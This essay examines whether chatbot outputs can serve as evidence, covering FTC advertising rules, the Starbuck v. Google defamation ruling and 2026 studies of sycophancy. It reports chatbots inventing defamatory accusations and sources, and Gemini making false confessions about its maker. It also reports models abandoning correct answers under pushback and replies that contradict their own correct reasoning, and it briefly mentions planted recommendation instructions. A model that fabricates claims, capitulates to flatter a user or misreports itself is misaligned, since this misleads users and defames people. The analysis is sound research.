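If a company told ChatGPT to recommend it, the recommendation is the company's own claim, not an independent endorsement. The FTC treats reviews as deceptive when a manufacturer pays for them on condition that they are positive, even if the payment is disclosed. Instructing a chatbot to give praise guarantees a positive result in much the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because an advertisement that disclosed the instruction, such as a banner reading "We told ChatGPT to say we're the best", would deceive nobody.

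### What the company would have to prove

The company is making two claims, that ChatGPT recommends its mattress and that the mattress is good.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides require an endorsement to reflect the endorser's honest view and forbid presenting it out of context. A person can meet the honesty requirement by meaning what they said, but ChatGPT's answers vary between chats, so one screenshot doesn't establish what it recommends. The Guides don't prescribe a test for this. A reasonable test would be to ask a neutral question, such as which mattress to buy for a bad back, in 50 new chats without stored memory. If a company's mattress appeared in only four of them, each time in a list of six, "ChatGPT recommends us" would be a distortion, even though the company could produce four real screenshots. Similarly, the FTC considers it deceptive for a retailer to label a glowing review "the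 most helpful" when the retailer chose it rather than customers.

The recommendation would also go out of date. An advertiser may keep using an expert's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe the expert still holds that view. In the FTC's example, a paint manufacturer that changes its formula has to check with the builder who praised the old one. ChatGPT can change even when the mattress doesn't, so each new version would be a reason to check again.

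ChatGPT's answer does not help substantiate the second claim. An advertiser can't use an endorser to make a claim that would be deceptive if the advertiser made it directly. If the ad quotes ChatGPT as saying the mattress relieves back pain, the company needs scientific evidence that it does. The FTC does not accept even real customers' testimonials as such evidence. Under these American standards, Burger King would have needed measurements of other burgers to support "biggest", whereas "most iconic" is largely a matter of opinion.

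The Guides don't mention planted recommendations, but one of their examples is similar. A trampoline manufacturer secretly runs a review site that looks independent, and the FTC calls the site deceptive because of that false appearance. A customer's assistant with a planted instruction also appears independent. But the trampoline company writes its own reviews, while a company that plants an instruction can't be sure any recommendation will appear. The FTC might find it easier to act against the button, which is presented as a way to get a summary but also plants the instruction.

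### What regulators have decided

The most relevant ruling came from Turkey, three months after the burger billboards. *Does Artificial Intelligence Tell the Truth?*, by the law firm Gün + Partners, reports that the country's Advertising Board first considered AI-generated advertising content on 12 September 2023. One advertisement used the phrase "According to ChatGPT" to present a company as Turkey's largest fashion retailer. A logistics company announced, "We asked ChatGPT, and we got the only correct answer!" A third advertisement called a channel the country's most iconic private television channel, using the same adjective as McDonald's.

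The Board suspended the advertisements because they claimed superiority over competitors without results from a university or an independent research institution. It also asked ChatGPT for a company offering fast, reliable and cheap logistics worldwide. ChatGPT answered that there were many and named several, but not the advertiser. When the Board asked "Are you sure?" about the retailer, ChatGPT apologised, said its data ended in 2021, and changed its description of the retailer from the largest to "one of the largest".

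"Are you sure?" is mild pushback, so the chatbot may have changed its answer only because it was challenged, which makes the change weak evidence against the retailer. The neutral question about logistics was a fairer check. Neither question was really necessary, since a company that claims to be the largest should be able to show its sales figures.

No regulator or advertising self-regulator in the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands or China appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on a claim that a chatbot recommends a product. The closest cases concern other issues. The National Advertising Division, which handles advertising disputes for American industry, has concentrated on what AI products can do. Its fourth AI inquiry in 12 months concerned a system for detecting falls, according to *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026). In a case described by the law firm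 Davis+Gilbert, the Division recommended that a service called AI-Pro.org make clear that it was not ChatGPT or OpenAI. That protects customers from mistaking one product for another, but it doesn't cover advertisers that quote ChatGPT's praise.

A German court has ruled on a company's responsibility for false statements made by a chatbot on its own website. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) summarises the case, which a consumer association brought against the operator of a medical practice's website. The judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, forbids the company to describe the doctors who manage it as specialists in aesthetic medicine, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It is not final, because the court allowed an appeal. A company that prints ChatGPT's answer on a billboard would have less of an excuse, since it has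 read the answer and decided to use it.

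## Starbuck v. Google: a chatbot's admissions in a defamation suit

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, is suing Google for more than $15 million over false accusations its chatbots made against him. In the suit, he treats two statements by Gemini as admissions. In one, Gemini wrote that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people. In the other, it blamed a "deliberate, engineered bias". In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss the suit. Adams counted both statements in Starbuck's favour without finding that either was true.

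### The accusations and the admissions

Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, and his targets have included Walmart and Harley-Davidson. His lawyers allege in *Complaint, Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Russell, Baughman and colleagues, 2025) that the trouble began in December 2023, when he learned that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was describing him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer. They say that Bard, when asked, also wrote arguments for executing him.

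The suit concerns 22 later statements, dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025. Starbuck's lawyers attribute most of them to Gemma, a smaller model from Google, and most of the rest to Gemini, which had replaced Bard. The models wrote that Starbuck had been accused of raping a minor, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. They cited articles that didn't exist, some under the names of real journalists. Google has not argued that any of this is true.

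Some accounts name the wrong product. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the claims as about Bard. A Google spokesperson quoted in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* said most of the allegations related to Bard's hallucinations (plausible-sounding inventions), which the company had addressed in 2023. But Google dropped the Bard name in February 2024, 18 months before the first of the 22 statements.

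Both admissions come from a group of Gemini replies that the complaint appears to date to 9 September 2025. On the same day, Gemini named four women, all invented, as having accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct. It also wrote that it had "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him. It called this "a deliberate, engineered bias designed to damage the reputation of individuals" whose politics Google's executives disliked, rather than a mere bug. It claimed that it had misinformed "approximately 2,843,917 unique users" and had tried to alert Google, which had refused to act. Later it wrote that Google wanted to silence "a vocal critic of their censorship policies" and that it was disclosing all this to expose the company.

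### The missing prompts

The complaint does not include the prompts that produced these replies. Starbuck's lawyers write only that Gemini made one admission "in response to a user prompt" and the one about bias "when probed". They don't name the user. Each prompt might have been an open question, a leading one, an instruction to write a confession, or the last of many objections, so readers cannot tell whether the admissions are concessions.

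Some of the wording suggests that the user supplied part of the story, as Paul Heaton did when he invented the architectural flaw that ChatGPT then accepted. Google doesn't call its policies censorship, but its conservative critics do. The wording is only a hint, because Gemini could also have picked it up from public writing about those critics.

Starbuck's own complaint gives another reason to doubt the chatbot's admissions. When Starbuck asked Bard in 2023 whether it had ever lied about him, Bard answered that it had, and added that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised to him. According to the complaint, Google had done neither. Starbuck is therefore asking the court to trust Google's AI about Google's conduct, even though his complaint shows that the AI had already made false claims about that conduct.

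The user count also looks odd. It is described as approximate but given to all seven digits. The lawyers present it as the total on 22 October, the day they filed, but Gemini seems to have produced it about six weeks earlier. They also say that the false statements were continuing, so a working counter would presumably have risen in that time. Gemini had about 400 million monthly users in 2025, so the figure amounts to roughly one for every 140 of them, which seems like a lot of people asking about one activist, even over two years.

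The complaint gives much less attention to a better piece of evidence for bias. In 2023 Bard wrote arguments for putting Starbuck to death but refused to write one for putting "AOC", the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to death for offending people. This is a single pair of answers from a discontinued product, and the two requests may have been worded differently. But other people could have tested for bias by repeating the comparison many times with other names, which they could not have done by getting Gemini to confess again.

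### From 2.8 million users to publication

In defamation law, *publication* means communicating a statement to someone other than the person it is about. If only Starbuck had read the accusations, they could not have damaged his reputation. Google argued that he had failed to say who received them or in what circumstances. Google also accused him of purposely misusing its tools to produce them (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Krista Baughman, one of his lawyers, called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".

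Google replied that Starbuck was being inconsistent in citing the 2.8 million figure. Most of his complaint alleges that the AI routinely makes things up about him, but he relies on the AI's own output for the number of people who received those statements.

That would be a strong argument at a trial, but Google made it in a motion to dismiss, which tests whether a complaint describes a valid claim before anyone has produced evidence. At this stage Adams had to accept the specific facts alleged in the complaint as true and draw every reasonable inference in Starbuck's favour. Delaware requires only that the plaintiff's success be possible.

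Applying that test, Adams wrote that rejecting the figure would mean inferring, in Google's favour, that the AI's answers were never true. It was "at least possible" that the AI keeps track of the users it gives information to, that its count was correct, and that Starbuck had not improperly manipulated it. If so, 2.8 million people had received something false about him. Somebody had also received each of the 22 statements, or there could be no suit over them. Adams therefore inferred that the recipients included at least some of the 2.8 million and not just Starbuck.

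This overstates what Google needed. Its argument requires only that the AI be unreliable, even if it is sometimes right. But unreliability makes the figure improbable but still possible, so a fairer version of the argument would also have failed.

The inference also depends on treating several products as one. For simplicity, Adams calls them all "Google AI". But Gemini wrote about its own users, and Gemma produced most of the statements in the suit. Four of the 22 statements date from October, after Gemini had apparently given its total.

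Starbuck had other evidence that people had read the accusations. A woman asked him whether "all those women" had accused him, because a member of her mothers' group had found the claim in a biography written by Google's AI. A stranger, citing the same source, believed that he had been at the Capitol riot. Adams accepted both conversations as publication of whatever those two people had read, even though the complaint doesn't name them. But the conversations concerned only the alleged assaults and the riot. Adams relied on the figure from Gemini to link all 22 statements to some reader.

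### From "engineered bias" to actual malice

Public figures who sue for defamation in the US have to prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. It doesn't require spite. The Supreme Court set this rule for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to other public figures. Both sides accepted for this motion that Starbuck is a public figure. Because Google is a company, he has to show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind, and by the end of the case his proof must be "clear and convincing".

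If it were true, Gemini's second admission would largely meet this requirement, because people who build a machine to spread lies about their opponents know the lies are false.

Google replied that manipulative inputs had produced the admission. Adams refused to assume this, again because the inference would favour Google. According to the opinion, the admission would count only if Google's AI could review and understand its own programming and design, knew from this that Google had engineered it to defame people like Starbuck, and reported this accurately to the person who asked. "Sensational as that theory may be," Adams wrote, the court would not disregard it before discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

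A chain of claims like this can pass a test of possibility even when it is very unlikely to be true. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there was one chance in ten that Gemini understood its own design, one chance in ten that Google had engineered such a bias, and, if both were true, one chance in ten that Gemini reported the bias correctly. The whole theory would still be possible, but it would have only one chance in a thousand of being right.

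Delaware courts don't have to draw *unreasonable* inferences, however, so Adams could have rejected the theory on that ground. Adams's stated reason for keeping it is that the exact capabilities of Google's AI are "not yet universally understood". This seems too generous. Researchers are unsure how language models arrive at many of their answers, but Google's engineers could look up whether Gemini had access to its training records or to a count of its users. And even a model that could read its own code perfectly wouldn't find the executives' political motives there. In Adams's defence, the court looks only at the complaint at this stage, so Google could hardly present its engineers' evidence.

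*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes the case as one in which a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". An informer's word is valuable when the informer witnessed the planning, but nobody has explained how Gemini could have done so.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written extensively about AI and libel, calls the admissions "red herrings" in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), published in The Volokh Conspiracy when the suit was new. He doubts that an AI's statements about facts or law are evidence of what the facts and law are, and he adds that the malice has to be Google's, not the AI's. But he thinks Starbuck might succeed on a different allegation, that Google continued to publish the falsehoods after its executives and lawyers knew about them.

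Adams also relied on that allegation. Starbuck had complained to Google on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee had corresponded with him. His lawyers then wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025, shortly before the first of the 22 statements. Neither side gave Adams those letters, but he treated it as possible that they identified the same accusations and reached the people who could have stopped them. Because the letters came before the statements, they could have identified those accusations only if the AI had already been making them. Google and Starbuck both know what the letters contain, so this question will be much easier to settle than whether Gemini understands itself.

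Adams lists the letters, the invented sources and the admission together as grounds for letting the case proceed. The letters and the invented sources might have been enough without the admission, but Adams doesn't say so.

### What the ruling leaves open

Adams expects the parties to investigate the bias admission again once discovery shows how it came about. The opinion also does not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for this motion that it can. Google's remaining argument, that Starbuck had suffered no damage, failed because he had described his emotional distress. There appears to have been no further ruling in the case by early December 2026.

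The opinion is easy to misquote. The court takes its facts from Starbuck's complaint and says near the beginning that it will not always use words such as "alleged". One sentence states, without qualification, that Bard "revealed" to Starbuck that it had been conveying falsehoods about him. Someone could quote that sentence alone as a judge's finding, although it only repeats Starbuck's allegation about what the chatbot said about itself.

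Discovery should produce the prompts. In its motion, Google asked who typed them, whether the questions were leading or open-ended, and whether the user was trying to find something out or to test the system. In Mind Matters' *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?* (2025), the lawyer Richard Stevens mocks this as the "Your fault for asking!" defence. Stevens has a point about the 22 accusations. If a member of a mothers' group asks who Robby Starbuck is and is told that he is a sex offender, what Starbuck typed on another day makes no difference to her. But the prompts matter a great deal for the admissions, because a user who asks Gemini to confess that Google's executives ordered a smear campaign has already supplied most of the content of the answer.

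Google could also check its records for how many people asked about Starbuck and whether Gemini had access to that number. Its training documents and its staff's testimony would show whether anyone had targeted him. If someone had, the documents would be far better evidence of it than Gemini's statements.

The ruling gives plaintiffs a worrying incentive. Anyone with an account can probably get some chatbot to produce a damaging statement about its maker, and a plaintiff who quotes that statement but omits the prompt may now have a better chance of surviving a motion to dismiss in Delaware. Discovery is expensive, so a company might pay to avoid it. But Google holds almost all the evidence that would prove or disprove deliberate bias, and a court that required proof before discovery would shut out honest plaintiffs too.

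Other courts may be less accommodating. The summary of *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026), a discussion recorded six days after the ruling, calls Delaware's pleading rules "unusually permissive". Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, a standard between possible and probable. A similar suit partly met that standard in September, when a federal judge in Illinois let part of James Keene's case proceed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, wrongly described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. As Bot Mutiny describes it, his case rests on the false summaries and on his having told Google about them, so it doesn't need an admission from the AI.

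### Courts that could examine the chatbot's answers

Google's main precedent, *Walters v. OpenAI*, was a Georgia defamation case that OpenAI won in May 2025, after discovery. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. The court had evidence of the warnings the journalist had seen, and expert testimony that Walters did not rebut. It concluded that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters also couldn't show that anyone at OpenAI had known the answer would probably be false. Adams distinguished the case partly because it was decided after discovery, and partly because Starbuck says he warned Google. If Google can later prove what its warnings said and who saw them, *Walters* will become more relevant.

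In three New York cases, judges dealt with chatbots' answers on a fuller record, though none involved an admission about the chatbot's maker. The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal court in 2023. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a man suing an airline, used ChatGPT for research and wrote a brief that cited invented court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it said yes. When he asked whether the others were fake, it said they were also real and appeared in well-known legal databases. Schwartz hadn't pressed for these answers. He later gave the court screenshots of them to explain his mistake.

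The court that had supposedly decided one of the cases confirmed that no such case existed, so Judge Kevin Castel did not need to consider whether ChatGPT understood its own output. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them. The screenshots helped show what Schwartz had believed, but they were no evidence that the cases existed.

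In *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education* (2024), a law firm that had won a special-education case asked the city to pay its fees and cited ChatGPT's answer about what lawyers like its own should charge. Judge Paul Engelmayer called this "utterly and unusually unpersuasive". The firm had not disclosed what information the answer was based on, and after *Mata* he saw no reason to assume that the information was real.

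In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a case in a state court that handles estates, an expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculation of a trust's losses, but couldn't remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot worked. Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular fund would have grown to, repeated the question on two other computers, and got three different answers between about $948,000 and $951,000. The differences were small, but the calculation has one right answer, and the judge concluded that any variation called Copilot's reliability as evidence into question.

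Schopf then asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, much as Starbuck's lawyers have questioned a chatbot about itself, and he cited its answer that experts should verify them first in support of his ruling. But if Copilot's arithmetic is unreliable, its assessment of that arithmetic isn't obviously more reliable. The varying answers were good evidence against Copilot, and the self-assessment added nothing.

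Judges sometimes accept evidence that involves a chatbot. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes a federal case about how to fasten an axe's head to its handle. The court accepted the expert because he had drawn on decades of experience and finished his report before asking ChatGPT, which only confirmed what he already thought. The court could therefore ignore ChatGPT's answer and still have an expert opinion. In Starbuck's suit, by contrast, the alleged figure of 2,843,917 depends entirely on Gemini's answer.

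### Whose statement it would be

If the case reaches trial, Starbuck's lawyers will presumably want the jury to see the admissions. Following Federal Rule of Evidence 801, internetcases (2025) defines *hearsay* as an out-of-court statement that a party presents as evidence that its contents are true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. Delaware has its own rules of evidence, but they closely follow the federal ones.

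The 22 accusations do not raise a hearsay problem, because Starbuck offers them as false statements that harmed him and is not asking the jury to believe them. He does, however, want the jury to believe Gemini's admissions about the number of users and Google's intentions.

Lawyers can usually use an opponent's admission despite the hearsay rule. The rule exempts a party's own statements, statements the party has adopted, and statements by people it authorised to speak or by its agents and employees about their work. If a Google engineer had emailed Starbuck saying the company built Gemini to ruin him, his lawyers could use the email without calling the engineer to testify or proving that the engineer had first-hand knowledge. The rationale is that a party can't reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself, and it can always testify to explain the statement.

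Gemini doesn't fit any of these categories well. Google did not write or adopt the admission, and has disputed it in court. Agents and employees are people, and American agency law has generally treated software as a tool of whoever uses it. Starbuck could argue that Google authorised Gemini's answers by releasing it to answer the public's questions, but releasing a general-purpose chatbot is not the same as choosing it to speak for the company about its executives' motives.

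A more basic difficulty is that Rule 801 defines a statement as something a *person* asserts. If Gemini is not a person, its text is not hearsay, and the hearsay rule doesn't exclude it. In *Malia v. State Farm*, as described by internetcases, the court rejected a policyholder's hearsay objection to a report on wind conditions because a machine or algorithm had generated the data. But if no person made the statement, it can't be Google's statement under the exemption, and Starbuck would have to show that the machine was reliable on the point. The wind report drew on radar data, storm models and real-world observations, and Starbuck would need to identify something comparable behind Gemini's user count.

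Treating Gemini as Google's employee would therefore let courts admit its claims with less scrutiny than the wind report would get, when they should get more. Haub Advocacy, a blog at Pace University's law school, points out that AI-generated text resembles human speech but has no memory or intent behind it and can't be cross-examined. It warns that juries may give such text undue weight if courts admit it as neutral.

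The answer changes when a person adopts the chatbot's words. Above the Law, a legal news site, reports that a company called Autofit admitted in writing to firing a worker for discussing pay, an illegal reason. At trial, the company argued that it had admitted nothing because ChatGPT wrote the statement. A company witness testified that she had wanted the statement to sound more professional and had pasted ChatGPT's output straight into the form. This is a poor excuse because the company adopted the text by submitting it as its own explanation, just as it would have adopted a letter drafted by a secretary. Human involvement can also make machine output hearsay. Mealey's *Magistrate Judge* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Florida rejected a translated text message after the translator, who had sent the original himself, relied on AI to help translate it.

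A court can still hold Google responsible for what its AI told the public. The German court that ruled against Aesthetify held the company responsible for its chatbot's false statements without treating them as evidence of anything. Starbuck can likewise win on the 22 accusations if Google is responsible for them. Using the chatbot's admissions as evidence would also require believing what it wrote.

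### The proposed Rule 707

The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a person would require an expert. A court could admit the output only if it met the standards for expert testimony, which require sufficient facts or data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026.

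Under such a rule, Starbuck would have to show what data Gemini's user count came from and how Gemini calculated it. The rule would not bind a Delaware state court, although states often copy federal rules. It also might not cover Gemini's more dramatic claim, about "engineered bias," because it was written for machines that do an expert's work. An employee who testified that executives had ordered a smear campaign would be an ordinary witness to facts, not an expert.

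Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports objections to the judiciary's work on AI rules: the burden on lawyers, rule-making that moves more slowly than the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI. It reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

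## How often chatbots give way, and what a published concession proves

Judge Adams had to decide only whether Gemini's admissions could be true. Researchers can measure how often a chatbot makes such admissions when they are false, because they can repeat the same conversation thousands of times and change one sentence. In 2023 Ethan Perez and colleagues tested whether models' answers shifted to match a description of the user, and Philippe Laban and colleagues tested whether models dropped an answer when challenged. The experiments of 2026 vary many more factors, and the results depend so heavily on the model, the question and the kind of pushback that a single figure for how often chatbots give way would mean very little.

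### Stating an opinion and disputing an answer

The largest experiment is SycoLens, which Huang and Zhang (2026) describe in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. Each test replays a short transcript containing a question, the model's earlier answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. A control run omits only the pushback, so Huang and Zhang could subtract the answers that would have changed anyway. They ran about 760,000 replays on eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the main questions, the models read 240 very short stories and judged whether what the narrator did was wrong.

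Some of the pushback lines stated the opposite verdict, while others disputed the answer without saying what the right one was. Models that gave way to one kind often hardly moved for the other. When the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control runs, but a mild challenge added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. Across ten of the models, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, so a model's rank for yielding to opinions did not help predict its rank for yielding to a challenge.

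The answer format also mattered. When the models had to say yes or no, the two rankings became more alike, and pressure often pushed answers towards "no" whether the question was "was this wrong?" or "was this acceptable?", even though "no" gives opposite verdicts in the two cases. The format can therefore influence the answer when someone demands a single word, as the campaigner did in the high-street example.

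Models gave way most where they were unsure. Huang and Zhang had put each story to each model 21 times beforehand. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger where those answers were divided than where all 21 agreed. But a model could still switch after giving the same answer every time. In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times, then switched to "wrong" after one fairly confident opposing line. Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5 hardly moved, even on stories where its own answers were divided.

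### Doubt, contradiction and persistence

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, compared mild doubt with flat contradiction. Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or invented. Asking "Are you sure? Please reconsider" changed 4% to 11% of the answers, depending on the model. Telling the model that it was wrong and that the opposite was true changed 15% to 34%.

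Jittham presents this as a test of AI agents, programs that work through a task in several steps, but the models had no tools or larger task and only received follow-up messages. The script contradicted whatever the model had said, so the user was right whenever the model had been wrong, which was about 40% of the time. By Jittham's count, 19% of all judgments went from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right. That should have cut accuracy by 13 points, but the reported drop is 6. The two figures can't both be correct, although either would mean that the pressure did more harm than good.

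Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, show how much the subject matters. They asked eight current models a question, then pushed a particular wrong answer or opinion three times. They switched off the models' extended reasoning and counted the conversations in which the model ended up endorsing what the user had pushed:

| What the user pushed | Endorsed by the end |
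|---|---|
| A wrong answer about an easily checked fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes four or more clues to refute | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

On the harder puzzles, the models endorsed the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually failed, but in only 3.5% of those about puzzles they usually solved. Two of the models, retested with reasoning at its maximum, never gave way on a puzzle or a set of equations. Giving way here looks more like not knowing the answer and following someone who sounds sure than like flattery.

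Plain repetition won endorsement in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more than emotional appeals (13.2%) or bad arguments (12.9%). Of the models' final endorsements, 84% had already appeared after the first push, which suggests that further pushing usually adds little.

A longer experiment points the other way. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a mistaken user who answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The questions contained false assumptions. By the fifth turn, GPT-5.6 Terra had accepted the false assumption on 25% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 51%, with two other commercial models in between. By turn 25, the range was 65% to 97%. For each model, these figures include a few questions on which it never gave the correct fact. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that sensors at traffic lights detect metal, but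 at turn 12 it agreed that they weigh the cars.

The difference probably lies in the user. Yang and colleagues wrote the user's lines in advance, whereas the user in SPINE responded to what the model had just said. When Tang and colleagues replaced SPINE's responsive user with a fixed script, DeepSeek gave way on 20% of the questions by the fifth turn instead of 50%. Paul Heaton's weekend with ChatGPT resembles SPINE's original setup, and Senator Sanders's single objection is closer to the first push in a script.

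Tang and colleagues also report that emotional appeals weakened the model's position more often than other tactics. But their simulated user chose when to use each tactic, and may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence about emotion because they changed only the message's framing.

### Right reasoning followed by a wrong answer

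Many current models write out some reasoning before they reply. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, examined that reasoning when a model first gave up a right answer. They mainly studied the open model Qwen3-32B, which faced eight rounds of pushback on each question. In about half of these first changes on two multiple-choice tests, the reasoning still reached the right answer but the reply gave a wrong one.

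One question was about where tonsil tissue occurs. After a single "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again and correctly concluded "The answer is C", but then gave the user D as its answer.

With reasoning switched off, the text before the answer was still right in only 13% to 15% of first changes. But reasoning was also associated with fewer lost answers on one of the two tests, where Qwen3-32B gave up 12% of its right answers with reasoning and 30% without it. The figures of about half rest on 67 and 40 changed answers, and the samples for other models are even smaller. However, Tang and colleagues also found that the reasoning of four other models contained the correct position in at least half of the cases where those models gave way. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply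 left the correction out.

A screenshot of the reply shows none of this. The reasoning is worth reading when it is available, because a concession that contradicts it is a poor basis for any claim. But the reasoning is not a reliable guide to the model's true opinion either. When Li and colleagues regenerated the answers to match the reasoning, accuracy fell by about two points, because reasoning written under pressure also contains the user's suggestion.

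### When pushback makes a chatbot more accurate

Giving way is sometimes the right thing to do, so counting abandoned right answers tells only half the story. The *capitulation rate*, $k$, is the share of right answers that a model gives up after pushback. The *correction rate*, $c$, is the share of wrong answers that it puts right. If the model starts with accuracy $a$, pushback destroys $ak$ of its answers and repairs $(1-a)c$. The change in accuracy is

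$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak,$$

which is positive only if

$$a < \frac{c}{c+k}.$$

The better a model already is, the more it has to lose from being told that it is wrong.

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, trivia questions and challenged each answer once, without evidence. Pooling the two models gives $k$ of about 0.42 and $c$ of about 0.13, so pushback raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 24%. The models started at 47% and 56%. At the pooled rates, a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right would lose 21 of those answers and gain six or seven others. These rates leave out cases where the model dropped a right answer without giving another, and counting those would lower the threshold to about 22%.

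The 24% can't be assumed to hold for the large commercial models. In a follow-up on eight models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that the balance between capitulation and correction improved steadily with size. Their largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, had a capitulation rate of 15.1% and a correction rate of 22.9%, which puts the threshold at about 60%.

They conclude that pushback is roughly neutral by 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), because the two rates are then about equal. I think this is too generous, because equal rates are neutral only for a model that is right half the time. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen answered at least 345 of the 568 questions correctly, or 61%, and its threshold was about 51%, so pushback on the whole set would have lowered its score by at least three points.

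Even two commercial models from the same company can respond to pressure in different ways. Huang and Zhang also gave six of their models arithmetic problems. Under most of the pressure lines, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation, and 85% to 94% of its replies with visible working ended up correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without visible working, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

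The length of the reply also matters. In *Room to Reconsider*, which sets out the threshold above, Lee (2026) told small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limited how much they could write before the final answer. With room for about 70 words, Qwen3-4B had a capitulation rate of 8.4% and a correction rate of 12.3%. The threshold was therefore 59%, below the model's starting accuracy of 66%, and accuracy fell by about a point, which could be chance. With room for about 750 words, the capitulation rate rose to 13.6%, but the correction rate rose to 43.2%. This moved the threshold up to 76%, and pushback raised accuracy by nearly 6 points. A user who presses a chatbot and insists on a short answer may therefore leave it too little room to find its mistake.

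Lee tested only multiple-choice questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of the models, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80% of its replies with an apology or words such as "You're right", but gave up only about 20% of its correct answers. A screenshot cropped after the first sentence would make many of those replies look like concessions, even though the model went on to repeat its original answer.

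### What a factual quiz cannot show

All of these rates depend on having an answer key. Moral and political questions don't have one, so nobody can count how many "right" opinions a model gave up.

A chatbot's good score on facts is also a poor guide to how it handles opinions. The eight models that Yang and colleagues tested almost never gave up an easily checked fact, but they differed widely on contested policy, the category closest to Sanders's question about data centres. Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's side in 0.4% of those conversations, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%. On personal choices, the rates ranged from 39% to 99.5%. Some of that agreement may be harmless, since people can usually decide such things for themselves, and the human graders had trouble telling "it is your call, go ahead" from a recommendation.

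A tester can check a model's opinion by arguing both sides and seeing whether the model agrees with each. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) did this 20 times per side. On whether cats or dogs are better, the model agreed with one view 100% of the time and with the opposite view 95% of the time. On remote work, it agreed with one side every time and with the other in 10% of trials, so it leaned one way. On the shape of the earth, it always agreed with one side and never with the other. The cats-and-dogs answers are almost no evidence of the model's view. Someone who publishes one of them can conceal this by not asking the opposite question.

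Self-reports about what a company did or how a model behaves are usually either true or false, but the user can't check which. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) checked some self-reports by asking nine models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would give up a right answer in a given school subject, and comparing the predictions with measurements. They tested three of the models both with and without extra reasoning. The predictions barely correlated with the measurements (0.04 on average). Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give up a right answer 0% of the time in every subject.

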